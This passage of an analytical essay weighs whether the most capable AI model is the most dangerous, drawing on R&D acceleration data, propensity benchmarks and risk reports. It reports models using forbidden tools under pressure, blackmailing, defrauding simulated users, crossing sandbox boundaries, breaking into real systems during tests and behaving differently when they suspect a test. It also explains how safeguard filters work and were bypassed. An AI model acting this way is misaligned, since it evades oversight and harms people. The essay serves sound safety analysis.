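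Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. That is more consistent with a single jump than with a lasting change in the trend. However, Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a larger class of models than the Opus series, so the comparison may reflect model size as well as the pace of research.

### Anthropic's judgement in April

A model meets Anthropic's research threshold if it can either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. The speedup must come from AI rather than from hiring more people or buying more chips.

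Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the bend in the line to human research. The staff responsible for the advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would help competitors. The bend also reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show what Mythos Preview would contribute to later models.

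Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four on average, compared with having no AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times.

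If the pace of progress rises as productivity raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's figures imply a power of about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Whether the threshold has been met could therefore depend on this power, which nobody has measured well, even if everyone accepts the staff's reports.

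Those reports are also weak evidence. The productivity figure came from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. The question gave 1.25 times as an example, which may have biased answers towards that figure. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

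Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily experience with the model. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on the company's automated research tasks, so evidence that it fell short had to come from ordinary work. In one case it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. In another it gave two confident and contradictory answers to a question that a single test would have settled, and ran the test only when the user asked. A junior researcher who regularly did this would soon lose their job, and a senior one would be expected to catch such mistakes in others' work. These examples don't show how often the model fails, but they show a lack of judgement that wasn't visible in its scores on well-defined tasks.

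### Why the rate can warn when the rank can't

Some model ranks first whether or not models are improving, so a model's rank doesn't show how much time is left to prepare. Suppose the top-ranked model scores 20 points below the level at which it could replace a research team. If the top score rises by 10 points a year, there are two years left to prepare, and if it rises by 20, there is one.

The rate of AI progress is useful for assessing other threats too. New safeguards, laws and vaccines take time to prepare however fast AI advances, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare them. Whether the acceleration comes from human ideas, more computing power or AI matters only for judging whether AI research has begun to speed itself up.

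Progress has sped up before for reasons largely unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The change came with reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training, so the gains may not extend to other work.

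Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out a feedback loop. It reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up much. That is reasonable but not certain, because good ideas may be getting harder to find. AI could then be doing a growing share of the research while the total pace stays the same. Using the ratio also requires assuming that a ten-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the ECI as at the bottom, which depends on the choice of curve.

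### What happens to tasks that researchers hand over

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished the work without human help:

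| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | Not given | 25%, August to mid-October |

Agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon for this work would be a few hours at most, much shorter than METR's working week. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the human effort and counted any need for help as a failure. But real research tasks are also often vaguer than METR's and depend on undocumented code and decisions, which probably explains some of the difference.

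OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement since March may also be partly due to a change in the tasks researchers give the agents. Suppose the agents' success rate stayed at 79 per cent on monitoring tasks and 25 per cent on tasks that involve writing code to run models. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the assigned work to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30 to 52 per cent without any improvement in the agents. It is just as possible that researchers who trust the agents more give them harder tasks, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

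Spending is another sign of how much researchers rely on agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month, and, when asked a hypothetical survey question, said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents. But these figures show only how much researchers value the agents, and some of the rise in spending reflects a move to more expensive models. The amount of code produced is also an imperfect measure. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

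The measures would give warning of different things, and each has its own way of going wrong:

| Measure | What it could show early | What it would miss | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a ranking | Which new model to test first | Whether progress is speeding up | Some model is first even if none has improved |
| Time horizon | Growing ability to work alone | Judgement, and work a program can't mark | Half of the attempts at that length still fail |
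| Slope ratio | Faster progress from any cause | The reason for it | One large jump can look like a trend |
| Staff surveys | Changes that benchmarks don't cover | Limits outside a person's own job | Enthusiasts may be likelier to reply |
| Documented failures | Which human skills are still needed | How common the failures are | The developer picks the examples |
| Success on assigned tasks | Which parts of research AI is taking over | Work that nobody hands over | Researchers change what they assign |

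Success on assigned tasks would probably rise before the slope ratio did. Researchers have to give work to an AI before it can speed up a project, and that project has to produce a new model before the speedup can appear on a chart. A developer that waited for the slope to change could notice the speedup a model generation late.

### The threshold since August

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's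 July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR carried out that review as part of a wider assessment, for which its staff spent eleven weeks working at the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

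If that guess is right, the human discoveries that Anthropic credited in April no longer explain most of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check the guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Epoch AI's own test of innovation in AI research gave a more cautious result, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers the title question with an early "no". The two findings are compatible, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

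Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Largely for this reason, they now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR had said it would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, or as much as 3 times. If it were 1.3, the overall speedup would be well below the 1.7 the forecasters attribute to AI alone, and they would lose much of their reason for shortening the forecast.

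## What a model can do and what it tends to do

The argument that the top-ranked model is the most dangerous depends on its fifth premise, that greater ability still means greater danger once a model's tendencies and safeguards are taken into account. Unlike safeguards, tendencies are part of the model itself, so they would matter even if every safeguard failed.

A model's capability is what it can do at its best, and its propensity is how readily it takes a harmful action when it can. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without being explicitly taught and conflict with the model's intended use. Loss of control requires both capability and propensity, because no person is asking for the harm. If intelligence and goals can vary separately, as Bostrom argues, a model could have one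 without the other, but only tests can show whether real models do.

*VirtualCrime* (2026) tested how AI agents commit crimes in a simulated world. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to cause excessive harm. The paper warns against calling a model safer because it scores lower on dangerous skills, since further training or better software could add the missing skill without changing the tendency.

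### Safety tests that measured ability

If more capable models did better on safety tests, a high capability ranking would be reassuring. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether they did. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured about 71 per cent of the variance. Then they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, so a positive correlation means that more capable models looked safer.

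| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical and power-seeking acts in text games | −0.50 |
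| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ETHICS and TruthfulQA benchmarks mostly test what a model knows. A model that learns more about morality scores higher on ETHICS but may behave the same as before. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They found that about half of the benchmarks they studied could be used this way.

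The more capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure behaviour. This supports the link between capability and danger, but only for the chat models of 2024, and developers can train models to behave differently.

The results for hazardous knowledge are the study's best evidence that rank indicates danger. More capable models knew more that could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the correlation was very strong. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, though the comparison is a little unfair because a score that combines 12 tests should correlate better than a single test does. But WMDP, the hazardous knowledge test, consists of exam questions, which are a weak guide to how much a model could help in practice and don't test whether it would be inclined to.

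### A forbidden tool under pressure

*PropensityBench*, from November 2025, takes ability out of the comparison by giving every model the dangerous skill as a ready-made tool. It has 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources. Each scenario comes with six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or the threat of replacing the model, which makes 5,874 tasks. They work like this:

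1. The model gets a job and two tools that could each finish it, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do.
2. The safe tool returns an error every time, with a message that the fault lies in the system and not in how the model used the tool.
3. The model has 12 turns in which to try again, gather information or give up.
4. A message increases the pressure, and the model gets another 12 turns. There are 12 of these messages, from increasingly senior people.
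5. The task ends when the model uses the harmful tool or has held out through all 12 messages.

A model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the harmful tool at any point. The table shows the scores for six of the 12 models.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
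| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Qwen 3 8B is a small model with modest abilities, but without pressure it used the harmful tool more often than any other model tested. The far more capable o3 seldom used the tool even under pressure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable and very likely to use it. A model can evidently be highly capable without a strong tendency to use a harmful tool, and vice versa.

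Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79 per cent failure rate comes from a test in which the safe tool never worked and a single use of the harmful one in up to 156 turns counted as a failure, so it doesn't mean that the model would choose the harmful option four times out of five in ordinary work. But when Gemini failed, it did so under little pressure, after about one message on average, compared with about six for GPT-4o.

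The models failed despite recognising the rules. When asked, they said in more than 99 per cent of cases on average that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool. The tool's name also strongly affected how some of them behaved. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's score almost quadrupled, although the instructions still forbade using the tool and described the damage. Testing o4-mini only with alarming names would have made it seem much safer than it was.

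### What a correlation of 0.10 can show

*PropensityBench* finds a correlation of about 0.10 between LM Arena ratings and safety across twelve models, and concludes that capability is largely separate from propensity. Twelve models are too few to establish this. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so stronger models might on the whole be considerably safer or considerably less safe.

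Using arena ratings, which reflect voters' preferences, makes a weak correlation more likely. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between arena ratings and general capability. If that also held for the models in PropensityBench, and the rest of the rating were unrelated to safety, a true correlation of 0.5 between capability and safety would show up as 0.31.

The tools were simulated, and models might behave differently with real ones. Some of the tested models had also helped to generate the scenarios. This gave them no obvious advantage, since two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, finished at opposite ends of the table.

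The large differences between individual models are more convincing than the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 68 points apart under pressure, while each model's score varied by less than a point between repeated runs. Even if the true correlation were 0.64, capability ratings would leave about 60 per cent of the variation in safety unexplained, so a top-ranked model could behave much better or much worse than expected from its rank.

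Later research used more models and found a less clear relationship. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. Among 21 models, those that did better on two knowledge tests tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. When the researchers enlarged the sample to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show that it had really changed.

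Wang and colleagues had also seen an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A strong correlation among a few models may therefore be due to chance.

Knowing who made a model was more informative. Among models with similar knowledge scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and for more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each developer contributed only a few models. They suggest that training choices affect behaviour a great deal, and a ranking by ability leaves out that effect.

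### When weakness looks like safety

A safety score can also be high because a model is bad at causing harm. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a simulated social network in which ten AI agents were told to defraud a hundred simulated users. The safety score was the share of users who kept their money. The capability score was a model's average result on general benchmarks, each rescaled so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1.

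The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models looked very safe because they defrauded only 1 to 4 per cent of the users. However, they had tried to commit fraud by starting private conversations with possible victims, but none of those conversations led to a payment. A more capable model that was equally ready to follow the order might have done far more damage.

Among the more capable models, propensity seems to have made a large difference to how many users they defrauded. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best or joint-best result on seven of the 11 general benchmarks in the laboratory's table but defrauded only 6 per cent of the users, while DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64 per cent of its private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's 60 per cent, yet defrauded only 17 per cent of the users. It was evidently persuasive enough, but it sometimes refused to take part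 when the purpose was obvious.

These results measure obedience to a criminal order, which matters for misuse but doesn't show what a model would do unprompted. One AI model played all the victims, and real people may be harder or easier to fool. The results also depended on the software. When DeepSeek-R1's agents could not cooperate, their share of victims fell from 41 to 17 per cent.

The laboratory reports that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and fraud fell gradually in newer models. At least in the fraud test, this could mean that models had become more willing to commit fraud, more skilled at it, or both. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, also fails to separate willingness from skill, because it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, although it had the second-lowest score on graduate-level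 science questions. On another safety benchmark, it failed to recognise 96 per cent of harmless records of AI behaviour as harmless.

### Rankings of capability and risk side by side

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ranks models separately for capability and risk. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. They cover:

- answering virology questions that could help with a weapon;
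- giving in to jailbreaks;
- overconfidence on difficult exam questions;
- lying under pressure;
- deceiving others in text-based scenarios;
- causing harm in text adventure games.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for both text and vision capability but only ninth for safety. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on average for capability and had the best Risk Index score, 33.6. By this measure, the most capable model was riskier than the second most capable, and the two were much further apart on safety than their capability ranks would suggest.

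Because the index is an average, a model that became 30 points less overconfident about exam questions would improve its index by five points without becoming any less deceptive. The virology and jailbreak tests also depend partly on how a company has trained its model to refuse, so the index measures safeguards as well as propensity.

More recent models show a similar gap between ability and safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI applies human rights to people's lives, scored 15 models in October on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. GPT-6.1 Sol led on capability by 0.54 points, but it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points less capable. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.71 points more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse at avoiding harm. The benchmark covers everyday harms, so the results are weak evidence about catastrophic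 ones, but they suggest that more capable models still don't automatically behave better.

### Why better behaviour can come with more risk

A low tendency to misbehave isn't enough to make a model safe, because expected harm also depends on how much people use it and what happens when it fails. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more risk from misalignment, where a model works against its developers' intentions, as models become more capable.

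1. Abler models are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, because they can do more of their reasoning in ways that people can't read.
2. People use abler models for more work, give them more access and check them less.
3. Abler models are better at doing damage if they try, for example by slowly sabotaging a company's computer security or escaping its control.

Of these three sources of risk, only hidden misalignment involves a change in what a model tends to do. Wider use and greater skill would add to the risk even if models' tendencies stayed the same.

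*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, gives Anthropic's reasons for considering the model its riskiest despite its better behaviour. The model could do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaved, its complex methods were harder for people to follow, and its users had an incentive to supervise it less. Anthropic adds in its risk report that the model's skill at software and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions.

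A simple formula combines these effects:

expected damage = number of tasks × propensity × chance that monitors miss the action × damage per missed action

The table applies it to two invented models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes tasks a month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Tasks with a harmful action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Harmful actions that monitors miss | 10% | 30% |
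| Damage per missed action | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Expected damage a month | 0.1 units | 1.8 units |

The newer model misbehaves a fifth as often as the older one but causes 18 times the expected damage. It would have to misbehave a ninetieth as often as the older model to cause no more expected damage. But much of the increase comes from how people use it. If its developer gave it only 1,000 high-stakes tasks a month, the expected damage would fall from 1.8 to 0.18 units.

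Redwood Research has guessed how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AI that makes AI research three times as fast, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of AI taking over the world. At ten times as fast, it would be as bad as a 5 per cent chance, and for AI that can just about automate the research completely, a 25 per cent chance. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before, which would put the company's models below the lowest of these three levels.

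These numbers are very uncertain, according to the essay, and they depend on whether people can still read most of a model's reasoning. But if the general pattern is right, risk grows much faster than ability: it increases twentyfold as the speedup goes from three to ten. That is a good reason to worry more about each generation of models than about the last, but little reason to worry more about the strongest model than about a close rival, especially if a company has given the rival more access and less supervision.

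### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. The risk it considered was that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A later Anthropic report gives examples, such as a model that manipulates an organisation's decisions or plants security flaws in important code, whether through a dangerous goal or an innocent mistake.

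In June 2026, Anthropic still rated this risk as "very low" for Claude Mythos 5, even though the model was far more capable than those of the previous summer. The system card's summary first gave the rating as "low", but the company corrected it on 25 June.

The rating went up to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI. The same risk report discussed an unreleased model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, so greater capability may have contributed, but Anthropic's stated reason was what models had done.

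Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several incidents during tests of the company's models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, much as OpenAI's models had at Hugging Face. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

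Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model was much weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos 5, so a model didn't need to be the strongest of its year to break into a real system.

The first three cases came from a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, or about one case per 47,000. A safety test with 1,000 runs would have about a 2 per cent chance of catching something that rare. Many of the models in those transcripts may never have reached the internet, so the rate among models that did could be much higher. In any case, a model can pass a large propensity test and still do something serious once many people are using it.

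### Models that suspect a test

By November, the models' measured behaviour had improved sharply. Pogorelec reported in Help Net Security that Anthropic had placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, and the less capable Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent.

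Mythos 5.2 was more capable than Mythos 5 but crossed the boundary only about a thirteenth as often. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that a developer can change a model's tendencies within months while its abilities continue to grow. Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low and did not return to its June rating of "very low".

One reason for caution is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's December 2026 article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

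If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of bad behaviour is an average of two different rates:

measured rate = s × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − s) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 3.1 per cent of test cases and suspects a test in 96 per cent of them. If suspicion makes no difference, its rate in real use should also be about 3.1 per cent. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the bad behaviour comes from the other 4 per cent of cases, where its rate is about 78 per cent. For a model with the same measured rate that suspects a test in only 10 per cent of cases, the second assumption gives a rate of about 3.4 per cent.

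This calculation combines figures from two different tests, so it isn't an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also think a test unlikely, or behave the same either way. But the calculation shows why propensity tests become less informative as models get better at recognizing them. More capable models are generally better at noticing an implausible company or an overly convenient temptation, so the results are least reliable for the highest-ranked models. A current frontier model would probably be suspicious of PropensityBench's broken tool and dozen increasingly desperate messages.

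A model with bad tendencies might behave well in a propensity test because it expects someone to be watching. Capability tests suffer less from this problem. A model can hide a skill by sandbagging, but suspecting a test doesn't help it show a skill it lacks. Success in a capability test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour in a propensity test.

Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do something it would avoid if it believed real people could be hurt. This may explain some of the summer's break-ins, since the models had been told to attack computers in an exercise. Even so, the systems they broke into were real, and a model that can't tell an exercise from reality is dangerous for that reason alone.

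A model's answers about its intentions may not match its behaviour. In *VirtualCrime*, the two Claude models often refused when questioned after the simulation, though they had behaved very differently during it. Records of real work are more useful, because real work is less likely to look like a test. But harmful actions may be so rare that reviewers have to search hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and they can still miss some, as Anthropic did when it first looked for break-ins.

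## Safeguards, access and models that are not on sale

A company can make a model much less dangerous without changing the model, by filtering what people ask it or by choosing who may use it. It can also make a mediocre model harmful by giving it careless instructions. Both count against the rest of the fifth premise, that safeguards don't break the link between ability and danger. Some of the most worrying models are free to download and others aren't for sale, which is a further problem for the sixth premise, that danger is highest in the top model on sale.

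### The risk of a model in use

Trained parameters on a disk harm nobody. The risk comes from a model in use, with particular users, tools and restrictions. For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = S × A × F × H

- **S** is the chance that the model's skill is enough for the attack.
- **A** is the chance that someone attempts the attack in a given year.
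- **F** is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop them.
- **H** is the harm if the attack succeeds.

The table compares an invented market leader that has strong safeguards with an invented model that is a year behind and has none.

| | Guarded leader | Unguarded model, a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Skill is enough | 40% | 10% |
| Someone attempts it | 50% | 50% |
| Safeguards fail | 2% | 100% |
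| Harm if it succeeds | 100 units | 100 units |
| Expected harm a year | 0.4 units | 5 units |

The older model is a quarter as likely to be good enough, but its expected harm is 12.5 times as high. The two would be equal if the leader's safeguards failed a quarter of the time. This result depends on the older model having a real chance of being good enough. If that chance were 0.5 per cent instead of 10, its expected harm would be 0.25 units, and the leader would be more dangerous.

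Multiplying the four numbers assumes they are independent, but in practice they aren't. A valuable skill attracts people who want to abuse it. Anthropic expects criminals to work hard at getting around the safeguards on its strongest models because cyberattacks could make them money. Attackers can also choose between models, so good safeguards on one product may send them to another.

People who can defeat a model's safeguards also tend to be better at using the model. Suppose half of the would-be attackers are novices and half are experts. The strongest model's help is enough for 10 per cent of the novices and 70 per cent of the experts, an average of 40 per cent. Its safeguards stop every novice but fail against 4 per cent of the experts, an average failure rate of 2 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.8 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, but the true figure is 1.4 per cent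 because all the successes come from experts.

A filter that stops most attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. A developer that notices repeated attempts and closes the account can limit the number of tries.

### One model sold in two forms

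On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model under two names. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations, beginning with its Glasswing partners. Both have the same trained parameters. At the time, Anthropic called the model the most capable it had trained.

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in the filters around it. In cybersecurity they work like this:

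1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation.
2. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request.
3. If the answer is yes, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead in Anthropic's own apps, and the user gets a notice about the switch.

Other filters cover biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). At launch, the filters activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, so the two would rank almost equally on office work and general knowledge.

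Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed greatly in their usable skill at cyberattacks. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a complete working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. Because Fable 5 passes such work to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable was almost no better than Opus at cyber tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. This slightly overstates the protection, because Opus 4.8 sometimes succeeded in the Firefox test. Still, an ordinary user could get only about a tenth of the success rate available to a Glasswing partner using the same model.

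This doesn't make Mythos 5 the more dangerous product. Assuming success on the Firefox task is a fair guide to S, the tenfold difference in skill would be cancelled out if Mythos users were a tenth as likely as Fable users to attempt an attack. Vetted security teams are probably even less likely to attempt one. Anthropic relied on filters for Fable and limited access for Mythos, and nobody has measured which left less risk.

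The filters held up well in most tests. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours to defeat similar filters on Opus 4.8. They found two methods that worked on single tasks but none that worked on all tasks. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. AISI's testers had more success. They got answers to single questions about attacks within a few hours, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps in a row. They had not yet reliably obtained a complete attack when Fable 5 went on sale. F is therefore small for a casual user but may be much larger for a skilled team with a few weeks.

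Filters don't protect against theft, because a thief who took the model's parameters could run it without the filters. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining unfiltered access to the model's biological skills if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the parameters. But Anthropic didn't believe any state was making this a priority. The risk would have existed even if Anthropic had never sold Fable 5.

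### Nineteen days off the market

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both forms of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to block foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The model's intelligence did not change while access was suspended, but almost nobody could misuse it.

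The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how someone could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

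Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report. But if its comparison is right, the safeguards failed on a task for which Fable 5's extra intelligence made no difference. This is another way in which S and F are related. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets slightly past them reaches only routine work. Counting every successful trick as a complete failure of the safeguards would therefore exaggerate the risk. However, a trick that opened up the whole range of attacks would matter far more than its rarity suggests.

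The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. A competitor with weaker filters could win over customers annoyed by the interruptions, so there is commercial pressure against keeping F low.

### Harm from a model that wasn't in the lead

Grok's record shows how much harm a company can cause through poor safeguards and instructions. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model, not the model itself. For about 16 hours, the account had been running on instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to reflect the tone of the posts it answered. These instructions led it to echo extremists, and xAI fixed the problem by removing them.

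In February, Musk called Grok 3 "scary smart" and was impressed by solutions that a person wouldn't anticipate. Grok 3 lost its lead on LM Arena in March, and xAI didn't launch Grok 4 until the day after the July posts. Anyone who read the instructions could have predicted the kind of harm those posts caused.

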